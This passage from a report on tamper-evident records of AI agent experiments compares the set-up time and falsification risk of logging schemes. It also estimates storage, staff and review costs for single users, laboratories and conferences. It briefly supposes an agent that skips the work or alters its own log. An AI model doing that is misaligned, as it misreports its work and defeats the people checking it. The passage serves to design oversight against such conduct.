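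| Set-up time | A few hours | Days to weeks | Years, including agreement on a standard |
| Who could still falsify the record | The user | The laboratory's administrators | Someone who tampers with the recording machine or steals the signing key |

For a single user, hashes and receipts add milliseconds to each run, and a free timestamp adds seconds. Such a user mainly wants to know whether the agent did the work, so the user's own ability to falsify the log matters little. Storing the log where the agent cannot alter it and inserting the numbers automatically are more useful than specialised hardware.

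A laboratory also has to store the files. The ten models in the example take up about 20 GB and cost roughly $5 a year to store at typical cloud prices. Storage costs far more for experiments with larger models or many saved versions, so the laboratory may decide to keep only the hashes and final models. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since someone has to maintain the log server and investigate gaps.

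A journal can check signatures automatically, but a person still has to judge whether the recorded code measured what the paper claims. At a conference the size of ICML 2026, spending ten minutes on each submission would take almost 4,000 hours. A conference could instead check every signature, read the code for a random sample of submissions, and look more closely at papers whose records have gaps.
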